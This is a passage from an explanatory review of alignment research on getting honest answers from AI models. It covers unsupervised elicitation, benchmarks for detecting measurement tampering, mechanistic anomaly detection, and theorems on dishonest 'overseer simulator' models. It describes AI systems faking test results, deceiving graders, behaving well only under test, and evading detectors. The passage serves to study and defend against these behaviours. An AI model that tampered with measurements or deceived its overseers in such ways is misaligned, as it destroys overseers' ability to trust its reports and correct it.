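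The researchers also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Consistency among its labels could not reveal this preference, because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with what the model has learned about good poems. ICM can only find concepts that are already salient to the model. According to the summary, people therefore still have to specify the task, and the method gives them limited control over the result.

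### Simpler methods that do about as well

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM mattered. The group included Fabien Roger, a co-author of the revised ICM paper. They first gave the model a few examples with random labels. This alone closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between the untrained model's accuracy and its accuracy when prompted with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so most of what the model had been missing must have been an understanding of the task and the form its replies should take.

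They then added bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as the examples for the next, and removed contradictions between rounds. If the model labelled two different answers to the same sum as correct, they kept only the one it was more confident in. With both additions, prompting recovered 83–100% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered 91–99% of the corresponding gap. These figures are comparable to ICM's, although the method never calculates mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues had considered the most important part of ICM. Bootstrapping may still increase mutual predictability indirectly, since the model chooses each new label based on earlier ones.

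Bootstrapping, the simpler method, also needs much less computation. ICM rechecks every existing label each time it considers a new one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original results. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Other researchers told them of similar problems. As with the weak critics, an overseer without correct labels would not have known when to stop the search.

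The TruthfulQA result has a more specific flaw. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, ICM's consistency rule for that dataset used the correct answers, because it required two replies to the same question to receive the same label if they were both right or both wrong. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that isn't the seat of a national government, and four of the replies are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule requires these replies to be labeled either all true or all false, so if the model is sure that one is false, the other three are labeled correctly without the model having to judge them. ICM's labels performed about as well as correct labels on TruthfulQA, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. GSM8K and Alpaca don't share the problem.

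All of these comparisons used about 2,000 training examples. When the researchers increased this to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly ten percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. They did not test ICM at this size. They think this is because a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, which a method that only draws on existing knowledge can't do. The tests also favoured the unsupervised methods in other ways. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that no existing technique performed reliably on datasets designed to be less favourable.

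### Where the supervision comes from

It is odd that a model can improve by learning from its own labels, since nobody has told it anything new. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the supervision was there from the start, in the text on which the model was pretrained. ICM and bootstrapping, on their account, search for the set of answers that the pretrained model finds most probable as a whole. They call the logarithm of this joint probability *coherence*:

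coherence = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

ICM's mutual predictability is nearly the same quantity, but ICM predicts each answer from all the others, not only the earlier ones.

The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set you get by choosing the best answer to each question separately. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which sauces someone puts on burgers and on fries. The model assigns a 30% probability to mayonnaise on both. Otherwise, the person uses mustard or something else on burgers, and ketchup or something else on fries, and each of the four combinations has a probability of 17.5%. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries therefore each have a probability of 35%, compared with 30% for mayonnaise. But the probability of mustard and ketchup together is only 17.5%, so mayonnaise for both is the more coherent pair of answers.

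Coherent answers can also be thought of as answers with short descriptions. Someone who shared the model's expectations would need about 1.7 bits to record the mayonnaise pair and 2.5 bits for mustard and ketchup. Looking for coherent answers is then a version of the old statistical advice to prefer hypotheses with short descriptions, except that the length of a description here depends on what the model already expects.

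Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a related setting, in which there are also N questions with correct labels. Suppose you choose the set of answers that does best on those N questions after subtracting a penalty for its description length. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy over all the questions is at least

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = 2 × (bits needed to describe the correct answers) + log₂ e

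With 10,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is about 85% if the correct answers take 50 bits to describe, and about 55% if they take 500. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the guarantee is weaker when the pretrained model gives the correct answers a lower probability.

They also prove that, in a certain worst case, the best expectations to use are those closest to the process that generated the correct answers. A pretrained model is the closest available approximation to that process. They note that this choice maximises a lower bound on accuracy, which doesn't show that it is the best method in practice, and that they have not compared it with the alternatives. For the case that matters most here, with no labelled questions beyond what the model absorbed in pretraining, they offer a conjecture and a heuristic argument.

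The theory explains the experimental results. A preference for poems about the sun is no more predictable to a pretrained model than any other arbitrary taste, so ICM can't find it. Bootstrapping approximates the same search, so it should do about as well as ICM. The theory also implies that consistency replaces the overseer's judgment with whatever the pretraining text makes the model expect. This may work well for the code reviewer, since that text includes many discussions by programmers about what makes code fail. It is less promising for a kind of flaw that nobody has written about. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining already makes most coherent but false answers improbable, though they leave open whether it singles out the right ones.

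In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues had a very small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, judge GPT-5's solutions to advanced mathematics problems. Some solutions were honest attempts, and for the others the researchers had told GPT-5 to be wrong but convincing. When the small model scored the solutions one at a time, it tended to prefer the deceptive ones. The researchers then grouped about five solutions to closely related problems and measured how much more probability the small model assigned to them together than separately. The honest solutions scored higher on this measure, even though the small model could not have solved the problems itself. However, GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions because it was instructed to, and Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same measure would expose a model that had been trained to deceive.

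## Detecting measurement tampering by comparison with trusted cases

Suppose the code reviewer relies on tests instead of reading the programs. A program may pass all its tests because it works, or because it overwrites the function that compares its output with the expected answer. The test results agree with one another in both cases, so checking them for consistency can't distinguish a working program from one that tampers with its tests.

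*Measurement tampering* means making the measurements of an outcome look good without achieving the outcome. One way to detect it is to collect cases in which the measurements certainly reflect what happened, then check whether a new case's measurements look good for the same reason. When the measurements are tests of a program, the reviewer only has to judge whether the program passes for the usual reason, not whether it is correct. The evidence comes from the activations of a model that predicts the test results.

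### Real and faked successes

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing this idea. Each case contains a text, such as a program or a plan, several yes-or-no measurements of whether the desired outcome occurred, and a ground-truth label hidden from the detector during training. In the *trusted set*, every measurement matches the ground truth. The *untrusted set* contains harder and more varied cases, some of which involve tampering.

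A case whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it didn't. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks real positives above fake ones.

A company might first train an AI to imitate people. Overseers would understand the AI's methods well enough to rule out tampering, so its work at this stage would supply the trusted set. Reinforcement learning might then lead the AI to get better results by methods that nobody can follow, and the cases where it uses them would form the untrusted set.

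The trusted set contains no fakes for the detector to learn from, which makes the task much harder. Roger and colleagues exclude fakes for two reasons. First, labeling a fake requires an extra check that the tampering didn't fool, and the researchers want methods that work even when tampering can fool every available check. Second, people may find it too hard to build a convincing fake while still understanding the situation well enough to know the truth.

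The method can tolerate some tampering in the untrusted set, because its main purpose is to stop training from systematically rewarding tampering. Suppose an AI fakes 1,000 successes in a week and the detector catches 800. If the developer penalises those 800, tampering should become less common, and a detector that improves with each round could eventually eliminate it. This doesn't help if a single action could be catastrophic. For such actions, Roger and colleagues suggest having the AI predict the measurements and checking for tampering before anyone carries out the action.

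### A stolen diamond with three good measurements

The vault dataset turns ARC's diamond story into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and then a "robber" run code that can change the list, after which the program takes three measurements: whether the greatest shine of any object in the vault is 5, whether the greatest hardness is 5, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the vault is printed. One fake positive works as follows:

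1. The protector replaces the function that reports the greatest shine with one that always returns 5.
2. It puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list.
3. It changes the vault's printout so that it always lists a diamond.
4. The robber removes the last object in the list, which is the diamond.

In a fake positive, only the rock is left, but all three measurements are positive. Trusted programs use 29 simple types of action that never produce fake positives, while untrusted programs also use 76 harder types. Of the 20,000 untrusted programs used for training, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 15% have a mix of positive and negative measurements, and the remaining 35% have only negative measurements.

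The other three datasets have the same structure.

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Trusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story really make its target profit? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | Stories in very simple English |
| Text properties | Does a passage meet the last condition in a list? | Whether a rewritten passage shows three features that this condition should add | Lists without the changes that best imitate those features |
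| Function correctness | Does a program do what its description asks? | The results of its tests | Programs of four lines or fewer, except wrong ones that pass some tests |

GPT-4 wrote the stories and supplied the auditor's findings and the "ground truth", so that dataset really tests agreement with GPT-4. The function correctness dataset is the closest to the code reviewer's problem. In one of its fake positives, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first. It passes both tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

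### Turning a predictor into a detector

For most of the techniques, the researchers first fine-tuned a language model on both sets to predict each measurement and whether all would be positive. They relied on ARC's idea that predicting the measurements requires working out what happened to the diamond.

One baseline uses this predictor's confidence that all the measurements will be positive. Another fine-tunes a fresh model on the trusted set alone. As ceilings, the researchers trained a probe, and separately a whole model, on the correct labels for untrusted cases. They compared these with five techniques:

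- A *trusted-set probe* learns from the predictor's activations on trusted cases whether all the measurements are positive. It could learn to detect either the diamond or the good measurements.
- *Probing for evidence of tampering* relies on failed attempts, which often fool some measurements but not others. A probe learns to tell trusted cases from untrusted ones with conflicting measurements. The researchers then apply it to cases with only positive measurements, hoping that successful tampering resembles failed tampering. In the vault dataset, this means training on 5,000 trusted programs and 3,000 with conflicts.
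- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives, both real and fake. The hope is that the fakes look less like the trusted cases than the real ones do.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive from the activations, then trains a probe on the trusted set. With h as the activations, the probe sees h − (h·n)n. Here n is an arrow of length 1 that points from the average activations of the other untrusted cases to those of the untrusted positives.
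- *Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the whole predictor further, but omits the "all positive" prediction for untrusted cases in which every measurement is positive. The aim is to keep the model from learning that a combination of tricks can also lead to that result.

### What the detectors caught

On the vault programs, probing for evidence of tampering had an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The paper is inconsistent about whether the best techniques came close to the ceiling. Exclusion fine-tuning seems to work for a different reason than the one that inspired it, because leaving all the untrusted positives out of training gave an AUROC of 0.90.

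Replacing the Python keywords and symbols with random letters barely changed the results. This suggests the detectors mostly relied on patterns in the artificially generated programs, not on what the model had learned about code.

Probing for evidence of tampering was also the best technique on the stories and the text properties, though it scored well below the ceiling on both. The trusted-set probe scored below 0.5 on the stories, so it tended to rank fakes above real successes. On function correctness, no technique beat the simplest baselines. The models were poor at predicting test results, and a program that fails some of its tests is usually wrong, so conflicting results are not evidence of tampering. This result is discouraging for the code reviewer, although the researchers could not tell whether the techniques or the dataset caused it.

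To set an alarm threshold, Roger and colleagues modelled the unlabelled vault scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for fakes and one for real positives, and aimed to let 5% of the fakes through. The two best techniques let through 3.8% and 3.5%. This is a good result for a method without labels, but in real data either group might form several clusters rather than one.

More seriously, the probe for evidence of tampering failed when the researchers added a note to each story on whether the auditor's findings would conflict. According to Roger and colleagues, the probe can learn to detect whether the overseer would find evidence of tampering, instead of whether there is any. It then misses a successful deception, much as an overseer simulator would. Training an entire model to recognise the evidence, without first training it to predict measurements, worked much better, and some versions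 reached 0.90 to 0.95.

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) instead trained two classifiers on the vault and story datasets. The two had to fit the trusted labels but confidently disagree with each other on some untrusted cases. Ideally, one would learn whether the measurements look good and the other whether the outcome occurred. Training repeatedly picked the untrusted cases where they were most likely to disagree and strengthened that disagreement. Since tampering makes failures look like successes, the classifier that answers "no" in these cases should be the one that learned whether the outcome occurred.

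This method uses no measurements from the untrusted set, so it might work against an AI that never leaves a failed attempt behind. On the vault programs, it scored within 0.01 of the method that probes for evidence of tampering, and on the stories it clearly beat the baselines. However, the overseer has to set a minimum for how often the two classifiers disagree. The researchers set it to 10%, which was roughly the share of fakes in the untrusted data. A real overseer wouldn't know that share, although Daniels and colleagues propose a rough way to estimate the minimum. The classifiers may also learn to disagree about something unrelated to tampering.

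Daniels and colleagues reran the older technique and got 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they quote from the original work. On the stories, the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 14% to about 4%, although they had not meant to change the method. They suspect random differences in how the predictor was trained. Until someone finds the cause, small differences between techniques on this benchmark mean little.

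### Looking for the usual reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in November 2022, describes a more general version of the idea:

1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and certainly is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation of how the predictor's weights, applied to those cases, lead it to predict images of a diamond.
3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, flag the case.

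Suppose the predictor simulates physics in detail. In the trusted cases, it predicts an unchanging image because light reflects off atoms that stay in place. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image still doesn't change, but the explanation is now that someone built an object that reflects light in the same way.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing by the model. Let f(x) be how strongly the predictor expects to see a diamond in case x. For a new case x*, the question is how much of the difference

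f(x*) − average of f over the trusted cases

comes from the causes that make f vary in the trusted cases. An odd input can pass if the model handles it in the usual way, and an ordinary-looking one can raise an alarm.

One of ARC's toy problems uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. A small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. In every trusted case, two sensors fire exactly 200 steps apart because one glider passes both of them. A detector should flag a case in which two separate gliders set off the sensors 200 steps apart, even though the readings are identical.

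### Explanations weaker than proofs

The second step requires an explanation, but expecting a proof is unrealistic. Proving that a simulated diamond stays in place would require deriving this from the motions of a huge number of atoms and ruling out every exception. ARC does not expect anyone to manage that for a complex predictor, but thinks a weaker kind of explanation should exist.

A *heuristic argument* gives a best estimate that later arguments can revise. It starts by presuming that quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For two quantities X and Y,

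average of X × Y = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The argument starts from the assumption that the covariance is zero, which is corrected when someone points out a connection. Suppose a network predicts a diamond only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on in 10% of cases. With zero covariance, the estimate is that both are on in 1% of cases. If someone then points out that both signals copy the same camera reading, the estimate rises to 10%. The shared reading explains why the signals agree. If both are on in a new case without that reading, something else is responsible, and the detector should raise an alarm.

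In 2022, ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation and already doubted that it could find the explanations it needed.

### Detectors on quirky models

Simpler detectors can be tested without an explanation. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used models like those of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule for Bob. The trusted cases were easy questions with Alice-like names, and the detectors had to pick out Bob-like cases among hard questions. They used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names not in the trusted set. With only one name of each kind, a detector could do well by registering that "Alice" was missing. Adding names made detection harder on most datasets.

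A typical detector measured how far a new list of activations h was from the trusted average μ:

distance = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

The matrix Σ records how the trusted activations vary, individually and together. A deviation of 6 counts as three units if an activation usually varies by about 2, but as only one if it usually varies by 6.

This detector had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B, but performance varied widely between tasks. For most of the arithmetic tasks, the best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect. For questions about the populations of cities, the average over detectors was 0.91 on Mistral but 0.49 on Llama, which is no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently.

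Using several detectors may not help much. The distance detector's scores correlated at 0.99 with those of a detector that counted unfamiliar sparse autoencoder features, so the two probably miss many of the same cases. Detectors that estimated how parts of the network affected the answer correlated less closely with the distance detector (0.60), but simply combining the two kinds brought no improvement.

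Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses probably need better ones. This is a fair conclusion, because an overseer can't tell in advance whether a new task will resemble addition or city populations.

### When honest work looks unusual

A program may pass its tests by an honest method that doesn't appear in the trusted set. Suppose 10,000 new programs pass all their tests, 100 of them by tampering.

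| How the program passes | Programs | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly, by a method common in the trusted set | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Honestly, by a method rare in the trusted set | 700 | 20% | 140 |
| Honestly, by a new method | 200 | 70% | 140 |
| By tampering | 100 | 90% | 90 |

The detector flags 460 programs, but only 90 of them, about one in five, involve tampering. Rare and new methods account for 9% of the honest programs but 76% of the false alarms. If the AI then starts using the new method for 2,000 programs and common ones for 7,200, the detector flags 1,702 programs. Only about one alarm in 19 is then correct, although the amount of tampering hasn't changed.

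If the developer withholds reward from every flagged program, 70% of the new method's successes go unrewarded. Training then discourages the kind of improvement the developer wanted a stronger AI to make.

Roger and colleagues answer that a tampering detector can also learn from untrusted cases, so it doesn't have to treat every unfamiliar case as suspicious. Probing for evidence of tampering checks whether a case resembles failed tampering, and a new honest method may not. They also consider false alarms less harmful than missed tampering, since penalising working code that looks wrong at least encourages code that works and looks right. This holds if the AI can easily switch to a familiar method, but not if the new method is the only one that works.

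### When tampering looks usual

The opposite failure is tampering that works through the usual mechanism. ARC argues that this may be impossible in the vault. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a replica that matches it atom for atom. Normally the diamond keeps appearing because small disturbances don't move its atoms. After the theft, it appears because someone carefully designed a huge disturbance to leave the same arrangement of atoms behind. ARC suggests that if the diamond does keep appearing for the usual reason, the robber arguably hasn't stolen it.

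How convincing this is depends on how detailed the explanation is. "The cameras see an object that looks like a diamond" covers both the diamond and the replica. An explanation in terms of undisturbed atoms excludes the replica, but it may also exclude cases where the owner takes the diamond out, cleans it and puts it back. ARC would need to find a level of detail that distinguishes theft from cleaning without anyone labelling examples of theft.

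Probing for evidence of tampering has a similar problem. Whether an AI defends the cameras against a hacker or hacks them itself, it may be in a situation where the measurements could easily have conflicted. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot tell the two cases apart.

The computation may not represent the difference at all. A simple test of whether a number n is prime is to divide 2ⁿ by n and check for a remainder of 2. Every prime above 2 passes, but so does 341, which is 11 × 31. The program does the same kind of calculation for 341 as for a prime, so nothing in it marks 341 as an exception. Better tests exist for primes, but an overseer can't count on finding one for every behaviour of a neural network.

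ARC replies that it expects the detector's task to be "radically easier" than a general search for hidden behaviour. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger must find the suspicious input, while a detector is given that input and only has to recognise that the model is processing it differently. To test this, ARC proposes a contest in which the defender commits to a detection method and an attacker then plants a trigger designed to evade it. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, so their scores don't measure how well a detector would work against an AI trained to avoid it.

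Such an AI would also learn to avoid failed attempts at tampering, which would leave the best technique without training data. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering themselves, or that developers could train a copy of the AI to tamper in an environment where it can do little harm.

### Who certifies the trusted cases

The method still needs a verification advantage for the trusted set, because someone has to establish that it contains no tampering. If 50 of its 5,000 cases are undetected fakes, a full explanation of the good measurements has to include the trick that produced the fakes, and the detector may then treat that trick as normal. Similarly, if a model gave honest answers in the trusted cases only because it expected people to check them, that expectation is part of the normal reason for its answers. ARC hopes to detect when such a model starts to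 lie, because its answers would then depend on its strategy and not only on its beliefs.

Certifying a set of trusted cases is much easier than judging every case, because the overseer can choose cases that are easy to certify, spend days on each one, and discard any that remain doubtful. The post *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that detecting tampering is more likely to work than learning from a weak supervisor in general. But choosing cases more strictly also makes the trusted set narrower. If the code reviewer certifies only programs of four lines or fewer, almost every useful program the AI writes will be unlike the trusted ones.

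## The sceptical view that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty

A trusted set gives the overseer correct labels, but only for cases that someone can certify. If the overseer could reward every true answer and no false one, honesty would be a model's best policy, even on questions it sometimes gets wrong. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with their football referee, supposing that an infallible video review checks each of his decisions after the match and that he earns a bonus for every correct one. During the match he still has to rely on his linesmen, so his best policy is to give his honest judgment.

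Sceptics think nothing can fully replace feedback that tracks the truth in this way. Their best support comes from two theorems by Friedl and colleagues, one about overseers who make predictable mistakes during training and one about overseers who make none.

### A weather reporter that cannot see the sun

Friedl and colleagues describe a model's training with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of what affects what. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for the model's decisions, and diamonds for the reward that training is meant to maximise. An arrow from a fact into a decision means that the fact is available to the model when it makes that decision.

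The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather, such as whether the sun was shining, from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. In the diagram, arrows run from the sunshine to the measurements, which it affects, and from the measurements to the model's answer, because the model reads the report. Arrows also run from the measurements and the answer to the reward. No arrow runs from the sunshine to the reward, because the developers see only the same report and cannot check for sunshine. The model may be able to infer the sunshine from the measurements, but training can't directly reward it for being right.

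The diagram also represents changes in conditions, each of which replaces the way one variable behaves. The reports might come from a hotter country, where the average temperature is 20°C instead of 10°C, or the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". If the gauge jams and the developers check answers against a second weather station, a good model will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other information it has. Friedl and colleagues call a model *robustly capable* if it gets as much reward as possible under every such change. They rely on an earlier proof by two of them, Richens and Everitt, that in almost all environments a model this capable must have learned an accurate picture of what causes what.

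### When the overseer makes predictable mistakes

According to the theorem on flawed feedback, every robustly capable model is an overseer simulator if the overseer makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable when, given the information available to the model, the answer most likely to be true differs from the answer the overseer is most likely to give.

In the code example, the reviewer misses most of the flaws that appear only when a program receives an empty list. A model therefore earns more reward by calling programs with these flaws correct than by calling them flawed, and a robustly capable model does so. According to the proof, such a model also has an accurate picture of the code. It believes these programs are flawed, so its answer is dishonest.

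The result is less sweeping than it sounds because Friedl and colleagues count a model as honest only if every answer it gives is honest. One predictable blind spot in the overseer is therefore enough for the model to count as dishonest. The model in this example would still report every other kind of flaw.

Real models also fall short of robust capability. When a strong model does better than the weak supervisor that labelled its training data, either the supervisor's mistakes were partly random or the strong model failed to learn some of them. If it failed to learn them, more thorough training could make it less honest.

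### When the overseer makes no mistakes in training

The company could avoid this problem by training only on short programs, which the reviewer always labels correctly. But according to the theorem on perfect feedback, even if the overseer makes no mistakes in training, a training strategy that is indifferent between capable models may produce the simulator if the overseer would make mistakes elsewhere.

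The proof relies on the accurate model and the simulator both getting full marks on short programs. If training might produce any model that gets full marks, it might produce the simulator, which repeats the reviewer's mistakes on long programs.

Friedl and colleagues define training as "indifferent" between two models if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. Given that definition, it is unsurprising that indifferent training might produce the dishonest one. The proof's main contribution is to show that a dishonest model with a perfect training score exists whenever the overseer would make mistakes outside training.

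The paper's abstract goes further and claims that no training strategy based only on behaviour can guarantee an honest model. This follows only if all such strategies are indifferent between models, but real training methods favour some models over others. In experiments, for example, neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, as Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. If developers could show that their training favours honesty, the theorem would no longer apply. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues looked for a reason why training would favour honesty and found a possible counterexample to every candidate.

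### Two pictures of the same patients

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different routes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI has learned that treatment A works for 40% of ordinary patients and treatment B for 60%. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure.

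The paper builds two causal models of the disease that predict the same outcomes for ordinary patients. For the new patients, one model gives treatment A a success rate of 20% and treatment B 80%, while the other gives A 80% and B 40%. Someone who has only watched the AI treat ordinary patients can't tell which model it has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose for the new ones.

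However, Bellot and colleagues also work out when past behaviour does rule out some choices. Roughly, this is easier the more common the new condition was in the earlier cases. Feedback on behaviour therefore narrows the range of possible models, especially when the model's later work resembles its training.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a parallel result for testing a finished model. If a model can pick up signs of a test, good results could come from a model that always behaves well or from one that behaves well only during tests. Telling them apart requires information beyond the model's inputs and outputs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) finds a similar ambiguity when the people giving feedback see only part of what happens. Even if developers know which part, the feedback can fit several goals. In the paper's proof of concept, however,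 modelling what people can see improves the results.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorem on perfect feedback doesn't give the probability that training produces a simulator. It would hold whether one training run in a million produced one or nearly all of them did. A developer who can accept some risk therefore needs separate evidence about how often simulators occur.

Some of Friedl and colleagues' assumptions make the problem easier than it is likely to be in practice. They assume that the model and its developers share the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. This excludes the model that tracks atoms and has no variable for a diamond, for which it is unclear what an honest answer would be. Dropping these assumptions would probably strengthen the sceptics' case.

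The theorem on flawed feedback also assumes that the model's answer affects nothing except its reward. The proof therefore covers a model that labels programs, but does not directly cover an AI that operates a vault and changes what happens inside it. Friedl and colleagues offer no solutions but hope that others will.

### What each approach adds

To avoid the limits the theorems describe, an approach needs either evidence about how a model reaches its answers or a reason to expect that training will favour the honest model. Weak-to-strong generalization and training on easy cases mostly use feedback on answers, so they need training to favour honesty. They depend on salience, meaning that "whether the code works" would need to be a more prominent concept in the pretrained model than "what this reviewer would say". This is plausible for code, but the theorem on flawed feedback implies that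 enough training on predictable mistakes would overcome the advantage.

Probes, comparison with trusted cases, and ARC's penalties on the reporter's computation all use evidence from inside the model, so the theorems don't directly apply to them. But training a probe on labels raises a smaller version of the same problem. On short programs, a probe that detects working code fits the labels just as well as one that detects code the reviewer would approve. Using a linear probe helps, because it is too simple to compute the reviewer's opinion itself. It can learn to detect that opinion only if the model already represents it.

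Consistency checks help less than they might seem to, because a mistaken picture of the world can be consistent. A reviewer who assumes that no program ever receives an empty list will conclude that the program is sound, that its error log will stay empty and that other programs can safely call it. These answers all agree, and a model that simulates this reviewer could give all of them. To prefer the true answers, the method again has to rely on a bias in learning, in this case what the pretrained model already expects.

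### Explaining the reviewer's labels

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful, and want to build the right bias into training from the start. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they propose a "Scientist AI" that would treat most labels as events to explain. Its training data would not state that a program is correct, only that a particular reviewer called it correct on a particular date. The AI would have to assign a separate probability to the statement "the program is correct" and consider it as one possible explanation of the label. It would then learn that the reviewer overlooks empty lists, whereas ordinary training would push it to overlook them too. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs would count as observed facts.

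Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training error, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C limits the factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Nobody has measured either number. The bound covers only serious harm, so it doesn't show that any particular answer is honest.

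The proposal depends on the AI preferring facts as explanations and extending their meaning to subjects where it has few direct observations. Bengio and colleagues present these as premises to test. They have no finished algorithm for sorting facts from claims, and they acknowledge that eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved". For long programs that nobody can check, "the program is correct" might still come to mean "a good reviewer would call it correct" to the AI. Friedl and colleagues write that their results apply to non-agentic systems such as an earlier version of Scientist AI.

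Harris and colleagues keep the flawed feedback but tell the model how flawed it is. In one experiment, a model judged users' answers to one-digit addition problems. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, and each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator could not be swayed. It then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions, although three of the nine runs failed.

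In some of the training cases, accepting a wrong answer earned less than 1 point, so the feedback already favoured the truth. The larger problem is that developers can't describe their evaluator's errors unless they know what those errors are. For example, a reviewer who misses flaws involving empty lists won't know to mention them.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sceptics propose instead to recover some ability to check answers. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, start from the fact that a cardiologist who may be unable to diagnose a patient can still say that the problem isn't heart disease. They take multiple-choice questions and assign each possible answer to an expert in the relevant field. For each question, they pick one of these experts at random and ask whether that expert's answer is correct. A "yes" identifies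 the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option.

The "no" replies are enough to estimate an AI's accuracy. A right answer never matches the option that the expert ruled out. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the choice of expert was random. This gives

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of the AI's answers that avoid the ruled-out option. With four options and a q of 90%, the AI's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

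A "no" carries much less information than a full answer. To estimate accuracy as precisely as with n full labels, researchers need n × [1 + (K − 2)/accuracy] "no" replies, where K is the number of options. In the example with four options, 386 "no" replies would replace 100 full labels. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, replacing them would take 7,100.

This kind of feedback can work like the referee's video review. Suppose training rewards the AI for avoiding the option an expert has ruled out. With four options, a true answer always earns the reward and a false one earns it two-thirds of the time, so the AI does best by honestly giving the answer it considers most probable. This holds even if no single expert knows the right answer, provided that the experts make no predictable mistakes in their own fields.

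Yin and colleagues tested the method with "no" replies generated from answer keys rather than given by real experts. On medical exam questions, the estimate averaged 92.7%, the same as the accuracy calculated from the full key. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate was 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from full labels, and it varied widely between runs. They also used such replies to guide an automated search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, though the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported the better one.

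For software, Yin and colleagues suggest asking the engineers responsible for different components whether a bug comes from theirs. This could help the code reviewer, but it fails when nobody can check even part of the problem. If a bug arises only from the way two components interact, every engineer might correctly clear their own component, and no expert would be responsible for the cause. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit open-ended problems that are hard to divide into options, or cases where people can no longer give feedback and the ground truth is unclear. A developer could train the AI on the questions that experts can divide among themselves and hope that it stays honest on the rest, but the theorem on perfect feedback shows that this would not guarantee honesty.

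## Does a strong model learn the truth or its supervisor's errors?

Friedl and colleagues proved that a fully capable model copies every mistake it can predict from its overseer's labels. Real student models copy these mistakes less completely, and weak-to-strong generalization depends on how much less.

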